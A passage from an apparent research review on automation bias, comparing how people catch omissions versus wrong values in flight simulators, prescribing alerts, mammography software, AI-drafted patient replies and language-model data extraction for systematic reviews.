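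The students made imaginary choices with no time pressure, and they knew the exact reliability of each source, which real users seldom know. The result shows that people can weigh a computer's advice sensibly when someone shows them the contrary evidence, but it doesn't show that they always will.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that attention is central to both kinds of error. They connect automation bias with complacency, an older term for poor monitoring of an automatic system. In experiments on complacency, people detected fewer failures when a machine did part of the work than when they did it by hand. This happened mainly when other manual tasks competed for their attention.

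In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people with several tasks take attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Because the machine is usually right, nothing bad happens, and they check it even less the next time. Noticing a failure can make them more watchful again. They make an omission error if they aren't watching a gauge when the machine misses an event, and a commission error if they don't look at the gauge that contradicts a false instruction. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's study of crews is consistent with this, since the trained students still followed 43% of the false instructions.

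The account works less well for people who open the right display and follow the machine anyway. Later simulator research found that some of these people see the contrary evidence and discount it, while others look straight at it without taking it in. Poor attention can explain the second group's behaviour, but the first group has judged which source to believe. A checker can likewise open the trial report, see 91 participants where the form has 100, and decide that there must be a good reason for the model's figure.

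Someone with a mostly reliable aid and too much to do might sensibly spend less time checking the gauges, even if that means missing an occasional event. In the 1999 experiment, though, students with the aid gained little from the attention it freed up. They followed the target with the joystick no better than students without the aid, and found the work no easier. They responded to more of the ordinary events, but the prompts alone could explain that.

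### Whether displayed errors are easier to catch

The terms used in the claim that omissions are harder to catch come from the cockpit experiments, but the error rates in those experiments were higher for commissions. In the 1999 experiment, students followed 65% of the false instructions and missed 41% of the events the aid failed to flag. In the crew experiment, the figures were 54% and 31%. The aid made six errors of each kind in both experiments, so the difference can't be due to one kind being more common, as it can be in a count of errors on finished forms.

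At the 1999 rates, and in the knee trial notation, the chance of catching a wrong value (*d*<sub>w</sub>) would be 0.35 and the chance of catching an omission (*d*<sub>m</sub>) would be 0.59. With three wrong values and five omissions on the form, about 2.0 of each would remain after the check. The total of 4.0 is almost the same as in the earlier example, where *d*<sub>w</sub> was 0.8 and *d*<sub>m</sub> was 0.3, but most of the remaining errors in that example were omissions.

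These numbers are not estimates for real checkers, who probably catch a larger share of errors than the students did. The students were busy with the joystick when a false instruction told them to do something at once. A checker can wait to deal with a wrong mean age on a form. The form may also show a quotation, and the checker's only task at that moment is to compare the two. But the experiments show that people don't always notice an error just because it is on the screen. Most students followed the false instructions even though the gauges that contradicted them were also on the screen.

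The training results give the claim about omissions some support of a different kind. Omission errors were less frequent than commission errors, but they may be harder to prevent, since none of the four remedies in the crew experiment reduced them.

### From a gauge to a study report

A student who missed an event in the simulator was sitting in front of the gauge that showed it. The students knew where all the gauges were and what a red zone meant, and without the aid they noticed 97% of the events in question. Omissions are harder to catch in extraction because the missing result may be in a supplement that nobody opened, like the falls in the knee trial.

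The cause of a miss is also less clear in data extraction. In the simulator, unaided students missed almost no gauges, so the aid caused nearly all the misses. People who extract data by hand overlook results too, so the 38-point difference from the simulator can't be applied directly to data extraction.

Some omissions leave a visible place to check, as a gauge does, such as an empty box for pain at twelve months. But the simulator had no equivalent of a false "not reported". When its aid missed an event, it gave no prompt, rather than a message that all the gauges were normal. Such a message might discourage people from looking even more than silence does, or it might give suspicious people something specific to check. The unprompted events don't show which.

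Checkers have more time than the simulator participants, who had ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red zone, because a trial report is still available the next day. They also don't have to operate a joystick while they check, so one of the main conditions for complacency seems to be absent. But other work can compete for attention in the same way. Someone with 45 displayed values to verify may put so much effort into those that they have little left for searching the report, particularly if the team adopted the software to save time.

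Parasuraman and Manzey's account also suggests that checkers could form bad habits and never lose them. People become more watchful when they notice a failure, but a checker who misses an omission usually doesn't find out, because the form looks complete and the analysis still runs. The checker then reads the next form just as quickly.

Doctors who use decision aids are more like people checking extracted data than pilots are, because many doctors can recheck the patient's record or X-ray before they decide.

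## Experiments with clinical decision aids

Hospital prescribing software warns a doctor who enters a drug that could harm the patient, and the doctor can look the drug up before deciding.

### Alerts that miss a dangerous drug

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient had a short history and a list of three or eight medicines. One medicine on each list was clearly dangerous for that patient, and the rest were safe. The students had to prescribe everything except medicines they believed to be errors. The software included a standard drug reference with the information they needed.

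Every student worked through three scenarios with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with none. Correct alerts warned only about the dangerous medicine. In the scenarios with incorrect alerts, the software gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. A student could therefore make both an omission error (prescribing the dangerous medicine) and a commission error (withholding the safe one) for the same patient. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always double-check and to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

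| Alerts | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Patients were assigned to the three alert conditions at random, so the rise in omission errors from 49.1% to 77.8% is good evidence that faulty alerts made students miss dangers they would otherwise have caught. Even without alerts, though, students missed about half of the dangers, which makes their task more like data extraction than the flight simulator task was.

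Correct alerts prevented most omission errors. Alerts would reduce total errors once they were correct in about two-thirds of scenarios, assuming that both kinds of error count equally and that the rates in the table don't change with the software's accuracy. This is only a rough guide, because real users would probably adjust to the software's reliability.

In 8.3% of the scenarios with correct alerts, students still overrode the warning and prescribed the dangerous medicine. They often justified this by citing the condition the medicine was meant to treat or the fact that the patient already took it.

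The patients were imaginary, the students had little experience of prescribing, and few had any training in electronic prescribing, so the percentages don't transfer to hospital wards. The comparison between conditions is more informative than any single rate.

### What the students looked up

The software also recorded when students opened the drug reference. The same research team analysed these records in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), leaving out the scenarios in which they had deliberately interrupted the students.

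| Medicine and alert | Students who looked it up | Errors among those who did | Errors among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, alerts switched off | 47% | 35% | 57% |
| Dangerous medicine, no warning from faulty alerts | 15% | 46% | 83% |
| Safe medicine, false warning | 49% | 46% | 83% |

The last two rows compare omission and commission errors in the same scenarios. The two errors were equally common among students who looked up the medicine, and also among those who didn't. Overall, students made more omission errors (77%) than commission errors (65%). This is because they looked up the dangerous medicine much less often when there was no warning to identify it than they looked up the medicine named in a false warning.

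This is the most direct evidence so far that omissions are hard to catch because nothing points to them. It also suggests that an omission may be no harder to recognise than a false statement once someone looks in the right place. But the students chose what to look up, so those who looked something up may have been more careful or already suspicious. Only 37 of the 240 decisions about an unflagged dangerous medicine involved a lookup, and the near-perfect match between the rows is probably partly luck.

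Nearly half of the students who opened the right page when the alerts were wrong still made the error. The researchers compare this to the "looking but not seeing" found in earlier simulator studies. It is useful for a review team to record whether a checker opened the supplement, but this does not establish that the checker took in what was there.

Alerts also reduced the time students spent reading the reference. Those who opened it spent 34% of their time on a scenario reading it when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were incorrect and 18% when they were correct. Another analysis of the same experiment found that students who made omission errors experienced a lower mental load than those who didn't. They may have been making less effort, since a lower load is hard to reconcile with simply being overwhelmed.

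### The effort of checking

Many researchers believed that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once, as the simulator students did with their joystick and gauges. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera questioned this in a 2017 review because studies had found the bias in some single tasks but not in others. They proposed that the bias depends on how hard it is to verify that the automation is working correctly. According to Lyell and colleagues, this difficulty seems to add up across simultaneous tasks, which would explain the earlier results with pilots.

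If Lyell and Coiera are right, checkers are likely to rely on the machine least when a value has a quotation beside it, and most when they would have to search the whole report to find a mistake, as with omissions and false "not reported" entries.

The prescribing experiment also tested the effect of task complexity. The simple scenarios had three medicines and six pieces of information that might interact, and the complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information. When alerts were incorrect, students made omission errors in 79.2% of the simple scenarios and 75.0% of the complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Commission errors didn't differ reliably either. Interrupting students to make them calculate a dose also had no detectable effect.

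These results are only weak evidence against the argument. Students without alerts missed the dangerous medicine about as often in the complex scenarios as in the simple ones, so the extra information may not have made it much harder to spot. The researchers suspect that the two levels of complexity were too similar.

The reading times suggest that complexity did affect how people checked. The median time per scenario rose from 2 minutes 45 seconds with three medicines to 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight, while the share of time spent in the reference fell from about 34% to 20%. Multiplying these figures gives about a minute of reading in both cases, or roughly 18 seconds per medicine with three medicines and 8 seconds with eight. The calculation is crude because the medians cover all the scenarios, while the shares cover only those in which a student opened the reference. Still, people may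 spend a fairly fixed amount of time checking, however much there is to check. If people checking extracted data did the same, they would spend much less time per page on a trial report with a 60-page supplement than on one without.

### Cancers the computer did not mark

In breast screening, specialists called readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be cancer. The marks are meant only to draw the reader's attention, and the reader decides what each area is.

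A cancer that the software fails to mark is much like a result that a model fails to extract. The unmarked area looks the same as healthy tissue that the software correctly ignored, and a results table with two missing rows looks complete. The evidence is available in both cases, but the person has to search where the machine found nothing. Mammogram readers have some advantages over people checking extracted data, because they have the whole image in front of them and are looking for one disease.

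After a British clinical trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied how the software's mistakes affected readers, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). A standard analysis had shown that the software made no net difference to detection, but when the researchers looked at cancers it had failed to mark correctly, they found that it "was biasing people's decisions", as Eugenio Alberdi put it in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*. Lyell and colleagues cite the 2004 study as evidence of omission errors.

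*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reports that the software helped some readers with some cases and led others to make mistakes, which the average had concealed. Equal averages in a trial of pre-filled forms could be misleading in the same way, particularly if the items that checkers missed were mostly harms or late follow-up results.

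In their 2009 article, Alberdi and colleagues also question the usual explanation, that readers become complacent. The bias could occur in people who said they mistrusted the software. They suggest three ways an aid could lead someone to miss a target it hasn't marked, and each has a plausible counterpart in data extraction.

A reader may stop searching an image too early and miss a cancer. The software's marks can cause this, because dismissing false ones takes time and attention that the reader could have spent on the rest of the image. Making the software more sensitive usually produces more false marks, which can reduce searching even by readers who don't trust the software. Correcting wrong values could use up a checker's effort in the same way.

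A reader may also find the cancer, decide to recall the woman, and then change the decision because the software marked nothing. The trial's procedure forbade this because the software was not meant to be used for diagnosis. Similarly, a checker in a review might notice a twelve-month result, see that the form doesn't have it, and conclude that the reviewers must not have wanted it.

Finally, a reader may demand stronger evidence before acting on a finding the software hasn't marked. Someone who would normally recall a woman because of a faint, doubtful shadow may wait to see whether the software marks it. Borderline items on an extraction form, such as an unplanned subgroup result, seem especially vulnerable to this. Asking checkers to search harder would not help with the second and third problems, because in both cases the person has already seen the item.

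Later experiments support the view that software errors can impair both searching and judging. *The message matters* (2024) summarises earlier studies in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software. False marks led people to report cancers that weren't there. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the software had given a wrong cue. The laboratory has found this effect on judgement in only some of its experiments.

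The order in which people see the marks also matters. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), some participants searched each mammogram before seeing the marks, while others saw the marks from the start. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. They missed more of the cancers that the software marked correctly (11% compared with 6%), but fewer of those it failed to mark.

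*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on how radiologists respond when shown wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

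Expertise helped, but false suggestions shown to experts still misled them about half the time. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they overstate the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice. Rating suspicion on a scale also takes judgement, whereas someone checking whether 100 or 91 people finished a trial can look up the number.

### A pooled estimate for one kind of error

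Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, went through 13,821 papers for her doctoral thesis and found 74 relevant studies of automation bias and complacency. She also published a systematic review with Roudsari and Wyatt that year. Four of the studies, all in health care, were good enough and similar enough to pool. Clinicians given wrong computer advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without advice. In the pooled analysis, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

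The 26% figure covers only commission errors, so it doesn't measure automation bias as a whole. Goddard chose studies of commission errors because she considered them clearer cases of automation bias. Three of the four studies, with 87% of the statistical weight, tested people reading electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders, so it is not closely comparable to the other three. Four studies are too few for a useful check on whether unfavourable results went unpublished. Studies in this field also rarely reported how often the computer was right, so the level of reliability that the 26% applies to is unknown.

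Goddard preferred to measure what she called negative consultations, in which a clinician answers a question, sees the computer's advice, and changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. Four studies found this in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, by Westbrook, it happened in 7% of cases, while the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. Because the clinicians answered before seeing the advice, researchers could distinguish errors that followed the advice from errors the clinicians would have made anyway. Researchers could measure omissions in the same way by asking checkers to list the results they found in a report before they saw the form, then counting how many they later dropped.

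The mammography studies in Goddard's review had mixed results. In four of them, inaccurate software made readers miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. In another four, readers found more cancers but also raised more false alarms, and some studies found no bias. In one of those, by Moberg, the software's false marks generally fell on things that people wouldn't mistake for cancer, so readers dismissed them easily. Some wrong values on a form are probably also easier to spot than others. A checker would reject a mean age of 540 at once, but a standard error entered as the standard deviation looks reasonable.

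### Doctors editing drafts by language models

Some doctors now answer patients' online messages by editing a reply drafted by a language model, a task very close to checking a pre-filled form. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes as factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

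The two-thirds figure combines both kinds of error, but the other results limit how much their miss rates could have differed. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four faulty drafts, for a minimum of 52 misses out of 80. An average of two-thirds means about 53 or 54 misses. No more than about 15 physicians can therefore have missed any one draft, so the miss rate for each must lie between 65% and roughly 75%. If the four drafts included both kinds of error, the physicians were about equally bad at catching them.

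With only four drafts, this could easily be due to the particular errors the researchers chose. Every physician worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes in replies they wrote themselves. The omissions also differ from those on an extraction form. A physician can notice that a reply lacks an urgent warning by applying medical knowledge to a short message from the patient, whereas a checker has to find a particular sentence or table in a long document.

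Doctors in real clinics seem less willing to accept the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before they could be sent. But an edit may only shorten a reply or change its tone, so frequent edits are weak evidence that anyone checked the facts.

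The pilots didn't consistently save time, either. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which suggests that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. If Lyell and Coiera are right about verification effort, this is worrying, because a doctor who finds thorough checking slower than writing has good reason to give up the tool or check less thoroughly.

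Other experiments with language models have focused on wrong answers. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a language model biased physicians' diagnoses even when it was wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI's help, including in cases where they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. About a third of cases showed an unjustified rise in confidence. A checker's assurance that a form is correct may therefore be weak evidence that it is.

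### Which comparisons are fair

Of these experiments, the prescribing study allows the best comparison of the two errors, because the same student could make both for the same patient. When alerts were incorrect, students made omission errors more often than commission errors, the opposite of the result in the flight simulator. The difference was statistically clear only in the simple scenarios with an interruption.

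But even without alerts, students missed half of the dangerous medicines, while they rarely had a reason to withhold a safe one. The result of comparing the two errors therefore depends on how one adjusts for these different baselines.

| Measure, with incorrect alerts | Omission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| Increase over no alerts, in percentage points | 28.7 | 56.9 |
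| Error rate as a multiple of the rate without alerts | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Correct decisions lost, as a share of those made without alerts | 56% | 61% |

The error rate is the right measure of which mistakes will be left in the finished work, and it is higher for omissions. The increase over no alerts shows how many mistakes the software caused, and it is far larger for commissions. The last row adjusts for omission errors having less room to rise. It shows that, if the faulty alerts didn't correct anyone, they turned a little over half of the otherwise correct decisions of each kind into errors.

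Comparisons across studies are much weaker. The drop in accuracy in Dratsch's experiment can't be compared with the rate at which readers miss unmarked cancers, because the tasks, readers and baselines all differ. Studies should measure the software's effect by comparing readers who examine the same cancers with and without it. Even within a single study, the difference in detection between marked and unmarked cancers can't be attributed entirely to the software, because software tends to miss faint cancers, which people also find hard to see.

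For data extraction, researchers could remove the difference in difficulty by testing both errors with the same item. They could take pain at twelve months from one trial report and give some checkers a form with a wrong figure, others a form with no row for it, and others a form that reads "not reported". A fourth group would extract the data without a form. Everyone would find the result in the same paragraph of the report, so if people were assigned to groups at random, any consistent difference between the first three groups would come from what the form showed.

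## Accuracy studies: how often machines leave data out

The number of omissions left on a checked form depends partly on how many the machine made. Researchers measure machine omissions by comparing a model's unchecked output with a reference standard. Their results vary widely, with missing items making up 88% of the errors in one study and about 30% in another.

### How the errors divide

The largest count comes from Li and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 extract data from the 58 trials in six published meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics. Of 22,196 errors, 19,470 were missing items, 2,459 were wrong values or units, and 267 were answers that were too vague. The total pools all three models and several prompts, so one hard-to-find result can be counted many times.

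The researchers told the models to write "null" for numbers and "not reported" for text they couldn't find. If the trial report contained the item, they scored either answer as missing. Their 88% therefore combines false "not reported" entries with items the models never mentioned, which would look different to a checker.

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, separated background information from outcomes. In mid-2024 they gave three models 36 studies of sepsis treatment and compared the output with data people had extracted for a Japanese clinical guideline. Each run covered 504 background items, such as participants' characteristics, and 208 outcome items, such as the number of deaths. These are the errors from the first run with the basic prompt.

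| Data and model | Missing | Wrong | Invented | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, ChatGPT-4o | 62 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcomes, Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcomes, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Background, ChatGPT-4o | 46 | 21 | 2 | 10 |
| Background, Claude 3 Sonnet | 15 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Background, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 | 26 | 11 | 2 |

For outcomes, missing items outnumbered all other errors by at least four to one. Claude 3 Sonnet, the best of the three, left out one outcome item in eight, and Gemini left out about two-thirds. For background information, Claude and Gemini produced more wrong values than omissions.

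The health economics case study, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, is a clear counterexample. On average, 13.4% of its items were incorrect, 5.3% were incomplete and 7.9% were missing. Missing items made up about 30% of the errors, or half if incomplete items count as omissions. Cost data had the highest rate of wrong values, at 25%. Wrong values were probably also the main error in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, where the GPT-4o system detected 97.1% of the variables but was accurate on only 72.6%.

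Invented values are usually the smallest group of errors. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found seven invented values in the output of two tools, Elicit and ChatGPT, or 4% of the extracted data. In the sepsis study, Gemini invented 11 values, which made up about 2% of the background items but about a fifth of its errors on them.

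False "not reported" entries were the most common error in Sercombe and colleagues' test of a customised ChatGPT, but in Schroeder and colleagues' study, the models more often gave inaccurate data than wrongly marked information as missing.

### From Claude 2 to otto-SR

An early test found few omissions. Gartlehner, Kahwati and colleagues (2023), in *Data Extraction for Evidence Synthesis Using a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 2 for 16 items from each of ten trials of psoriasis drugs. The model made six errors in 160 items. Four were omissions of available data, including a p-value and a trial's registration number. One was a rounding error. The most serious was an effect estimate that combined figures for the wrong dose with figures that seemed to be invented.

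Much of this test was easy. The items included the first author's name and the source of funding, and the only results to extract were those for each trial's primary outcome. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, another team gave Claude 2 a 58-item form for ten trials. The overall share correct was similar, at 94.8%, but it was 78% in the weakest of six categories.

Gartlehner and colleagues also ran the same prompts twice more, four weeks later. The model made five errors in one run and eight in the other, mostly in items it had got right the first time. Answers about outcomes seem especially unstable. In the sepsis study, average agreement between a model's outcome answers across three sessions ranged from 45% for ChatGPT-4o to 66% for Claude 3 Sonnet. A checker therefore can't assume that a model that found a result during a pilot will find it again.

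Researchers have since run much larger tests. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) evaluated otto-SR, a system that screens articles, extracts data and assesses the risk of bias. On 4,495 data points from 495 studies, it was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. Adjudicators made the reference standard by reviewing the original reviews' data without knowing its source.

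This is much stronger evidence of general ability than the Claude 2 test, and it is a reason not to assume that human extraction is safer. But the published accuracy figure counts omissions and wrong values together, so it doesn't show how many of the system's roughly 310 errors were omissions. The test also averaged only nine data points per study, far fewer than many extraction forms require.

Some studies use two models and compare their answers. According to the review article *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were right 94% of the time when they agreed, and comparing them cut invented values from about 2.5% to 0.25%. Two models are unlikely to invent the same number, but they could easily overlook the same paragraph. These figures don't measure how often that happens.

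A more recent model, GPT-5.2, still had trouble with complicated results. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested it on 52 papers from five fields. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.45 when it had to list methods or variables separately, and 0.22 when it had to link them with each other or with their units and results.

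Recall often fell sharply before precision did, but low recall can reflect incorrect records as well as missing ones. A linked record counted as correct only if every part matched, so a correct number attached to the wrong variable also lowered recall. Among 4,430 incorrect records from the two models in the study, 688 had the right pair of variables but swapped cause and outcome.

Later models can process longer documents, and researchers now test them on harder data. But none of these studies gave Claude 2 and a recent model the same reports and counted their omissions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The most detailed counts are also for models that their developers have since replaced.

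### Where omissions cluster

Li and colleagues divided most of their errors by type of data.

| Type of data | Missing | Wrong value or unit | Too vague | Missing as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 14,497 | 738 | 0 | 95% |
| Adverse events and dropouts | 461 | 30 | 1 | 94% |
| General study details | 372 | 58 | 0 | 87% |
| Participants | 2,522 | 938 | 6 | 73% |
| Study design | 367 | 122 | 27 | 71% |
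| Treatments | 142 | 15 | 63 | 65% |

The last column is a share of errors, so it doesn't mean the models missed 94% of adverse events. (The percentages were calculated from the counts because the printed percentage for adverse events doesn't match them.) Recall gives a better idea of how often the models missed items. With a general prompt, the three models' recall was between 21% and 45% for statistical results, compared with 52% to 75% for basic study information. Sercombe and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap. Their customised ChatGPT agreed with a human reviewer on 77.5% of statistical results and 90.8% of study characteristics in the same review.

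Outcomes measured at several follow-up times seem to be a particular problem. One of the six meta-analyses that Li and colleagues used compared treatments for wrist fractures and required data on range of motion and grip strength at three, six and twelve months. For that meta-analysis, GPT-4o-mini's recall for statistical results fell to about 16%, and 2,377 of its 2,437 outcome errors were missing items.

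Machines may also omit more data from papers with many results. Tan and D'Souza report an average recall of 0.45 for papers with one to five linked results and 0.32 for those with 31 or more. Both figures call for caution because they are hard to reconcile with the F1 score of 0.00 that the paper also gives for the same task.

Evidence on the other likely sources of omissions is thinner. One model's omission of 2 of 12 subgroup rows from the IPSOS lung cancer trial is only a single example. None of these studies reports a separate omission rate for figures or supplements. Trials with more than two groups should produce more omissions because they report more results, but Claude 2's worst error in such a trial was to give figures for the wrong dose.

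Omissions can also concentrate in a single field of an otherwise excellent extraction. In *From archive to resource* (2026), researchers extracted 44 fields from 205 reports of animal studies at Bayer, with an average recall of 95.8%. For the country of the animals' supplier, precision was 93.4% but recall was only 35.5%. A checker who knew only the average would have no reason to look up the supplier's country in every report.

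### Why a model misses a result

Sometimes a model leaves data out because it never received the document that contains them. In the Claude 2 test, the human extractors twice took details of the eligibility criteria from companion papers about the same trial. Gartlehner and colleagues hadn't given the model those papers, so they didn't count the missing details as errors. That is a fair way to judge the model, but a review that left out the companion papers would still lack those details.

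The same problem affects data on harms. According to *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025), trial registries often list many secondary outcomes and adverse events, while journal articles emphasise the primary outcomes. A model that reads only the article can extract everything in it and still miss a harm recorded in the registry.

A system may also give the model only part of a document. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, criticise a study in which OpenAI's o3 model received the first 10,000 characters of each article, roughly 1,500 words, which will often end before the results begin. Other systems, including the pipeline in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software selects passages that seem relevant to a question and gives only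 those to the model. If the software fails to select the paragraph on pain at twelve months, the model can't extract that result.

Text can also disappear when software converts a PDF into a form the model can use. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*, an early comparison of Claude 2 and GPT-4, stresses the importance of reading PDFs accurately. The automated review system *meta-pipe* (2026) can't reliably extract data from figures, supplements or complex multi-page tables, as its developers acknowledge. The otto-SR project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes a pipeline in which Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs to structured text and o3-mini-high extracts the data. In a pipeline like this, the second model can't recover a table that the first one drops.

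Even when the model has the text, the prompt may lead it to omit a result. Li and colleagues used a general prompt that asked for all outcomes but told the models to prioritise the final follow-up and only list the other time points. For adverse events, it asked for exact values for each type only if the report covered fewer than three types. A model could follow these instructions and still leave out a three-month result or most of a long table of harms.

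The researchers then wrote prompts that named the outcomes each meta-analysis needed, such as bone density at the hip and spine. Gemini's recall for statistical results rose from 45% to 76%, and Grok's from 39% to 70%, so the models had been able to read many of the results they left out. The rule about final follow-up can't have been the main cause of the omissions, because the new prompts seem to have kept it.

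The design of the form can also cause omissions. If a form has one box for "pain" and the trial measured pain at three, six and twelve months, the model has to choose one result or put all three in the same box. If it enters only the three-month score, a checker who looks up the number will find it correct, and because the box is full, nothing suggests that two other results are missing.

### How scoring can hide omissions

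A study that scores only the filled cells of a form measures precision, and can make a large improvement look like a decline. Grok's results in Li and colleagues' study are an example. The table converts Grok's precision and recall for statistical results into approximate counts per 1,000 items the reviewers wanted.

| Prompt given to Grok | Filled | Right | Wrong | Missing | Precision | Recall |
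|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 414 | 389 | 25 | 586 | 94% | 39% |
| Naming the outcomes | 757 | 697 | 60 | 243 | 92% | 70% |

The better prompt cut omissions by more than half, but the share of filled cells that were correct fell by two percentage points. Researchers who looked only at the filled cells would conclude that the general prompt was slightly better.

A reference standard can hide omissions if the people who made it overlooked the same items as the machine. In the knee trial, the model extracted 42 of the 50 items correctly, got three wrong and left out five. Suppose the people who made the reference standard overlooked three items. The model also left out two of these, the number of falls and the result for participants over 65, but correctly extracted the third, the length of each exercise session.

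If the researchers consult the trial report wherever the model and the reference standard disagree, they will find the session length and add it to the standard. The falls and the result for older participants are missing from both, so they cause no disagreement. The corrected standard has 48 items, so the researchers calculate the model's recall as 42/48, or 88%, but its true recall is 84%. They also count three omissions instead of five.

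Comparisons of this kind probably undercount omissions more than wrong values. An omission goes undetected if the people and the model both overlook a result, which is quite likely if the result is somewhere obscure. A wrong value goes undetected only if both enter the same wrong figure.

In their test of Claude 2, Gartlehner and colleagues consulted the trial reports only where Claude and the reference data disagreed. The model's six errors are therefore a minimum, since this method would miss any error that also appeared in the reference data. One person had extracted the reference data and another had checked them, yet the researchers found 21 minor errors in them, including missing exclusion criteria and baseline characteristics.

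The choice of items can also limit what a test can detect. Li and colleagues extracted their reference data afresh from the trial reports, but only for outcomes that the published meta-analyses had used. If the original reviewers overlooked an outcome in every trial, finding or missing it wouldn't change a model's score. *ClinicalTrialsHub* has a similar limitation because it uses registry records as its reference. When a model finds a valid item in an article that is absent from the registry record, the study labels it "extra valid" and doesn't score it.

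Lenient scoring rules miss smaller omissions. Oami and colleagues recorded no error for a background item if the model captured about 80% of the information, so a model could leave out one of five exclusion criteria without being marked wrong. The study that Challener and O'Horo criticise reported 100% accuracy, but its seven fields covered items such as theme, place and a brief summary, and none covered numerical results.

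Scoring can also make omissions look more common than they are. Schroeder and colleagues found that inaccurate answers were more common than false "not reported" entries, even though their models' precision of 90% to 93% and recall of 61% to 76% suggest many omissions. At the highest recall, 76%, a model fails on 24 of every 100 available items. If at least 12 of those failures are wrong values, precision in the ordinary sense can't exceed 76/88, or 86%. The reported precision is higher, so the scoring must have counted many wrong values against recall alone.

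## Trials of people checking extracted data

The most direct evidence on how many omissions checkers find comes from trials in which people verify a form that another person or a machine has filled in. A model's unchecked output shows only how many omissions there are to find. The earliest of these trials predate language models, so people did both the extraction and the checking.

### A checker compared with a second extractor

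A second person can check the first person's form, or extract the data independently and compare the two forms. Buscemi and colleagues (2006) tried both methods on 30 randomised trials in a pilot study, randomly assigning reviewers to extract or verify. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, report the pilot's error rates as 17.7% with a checker and 14.5% with two independent extractors.

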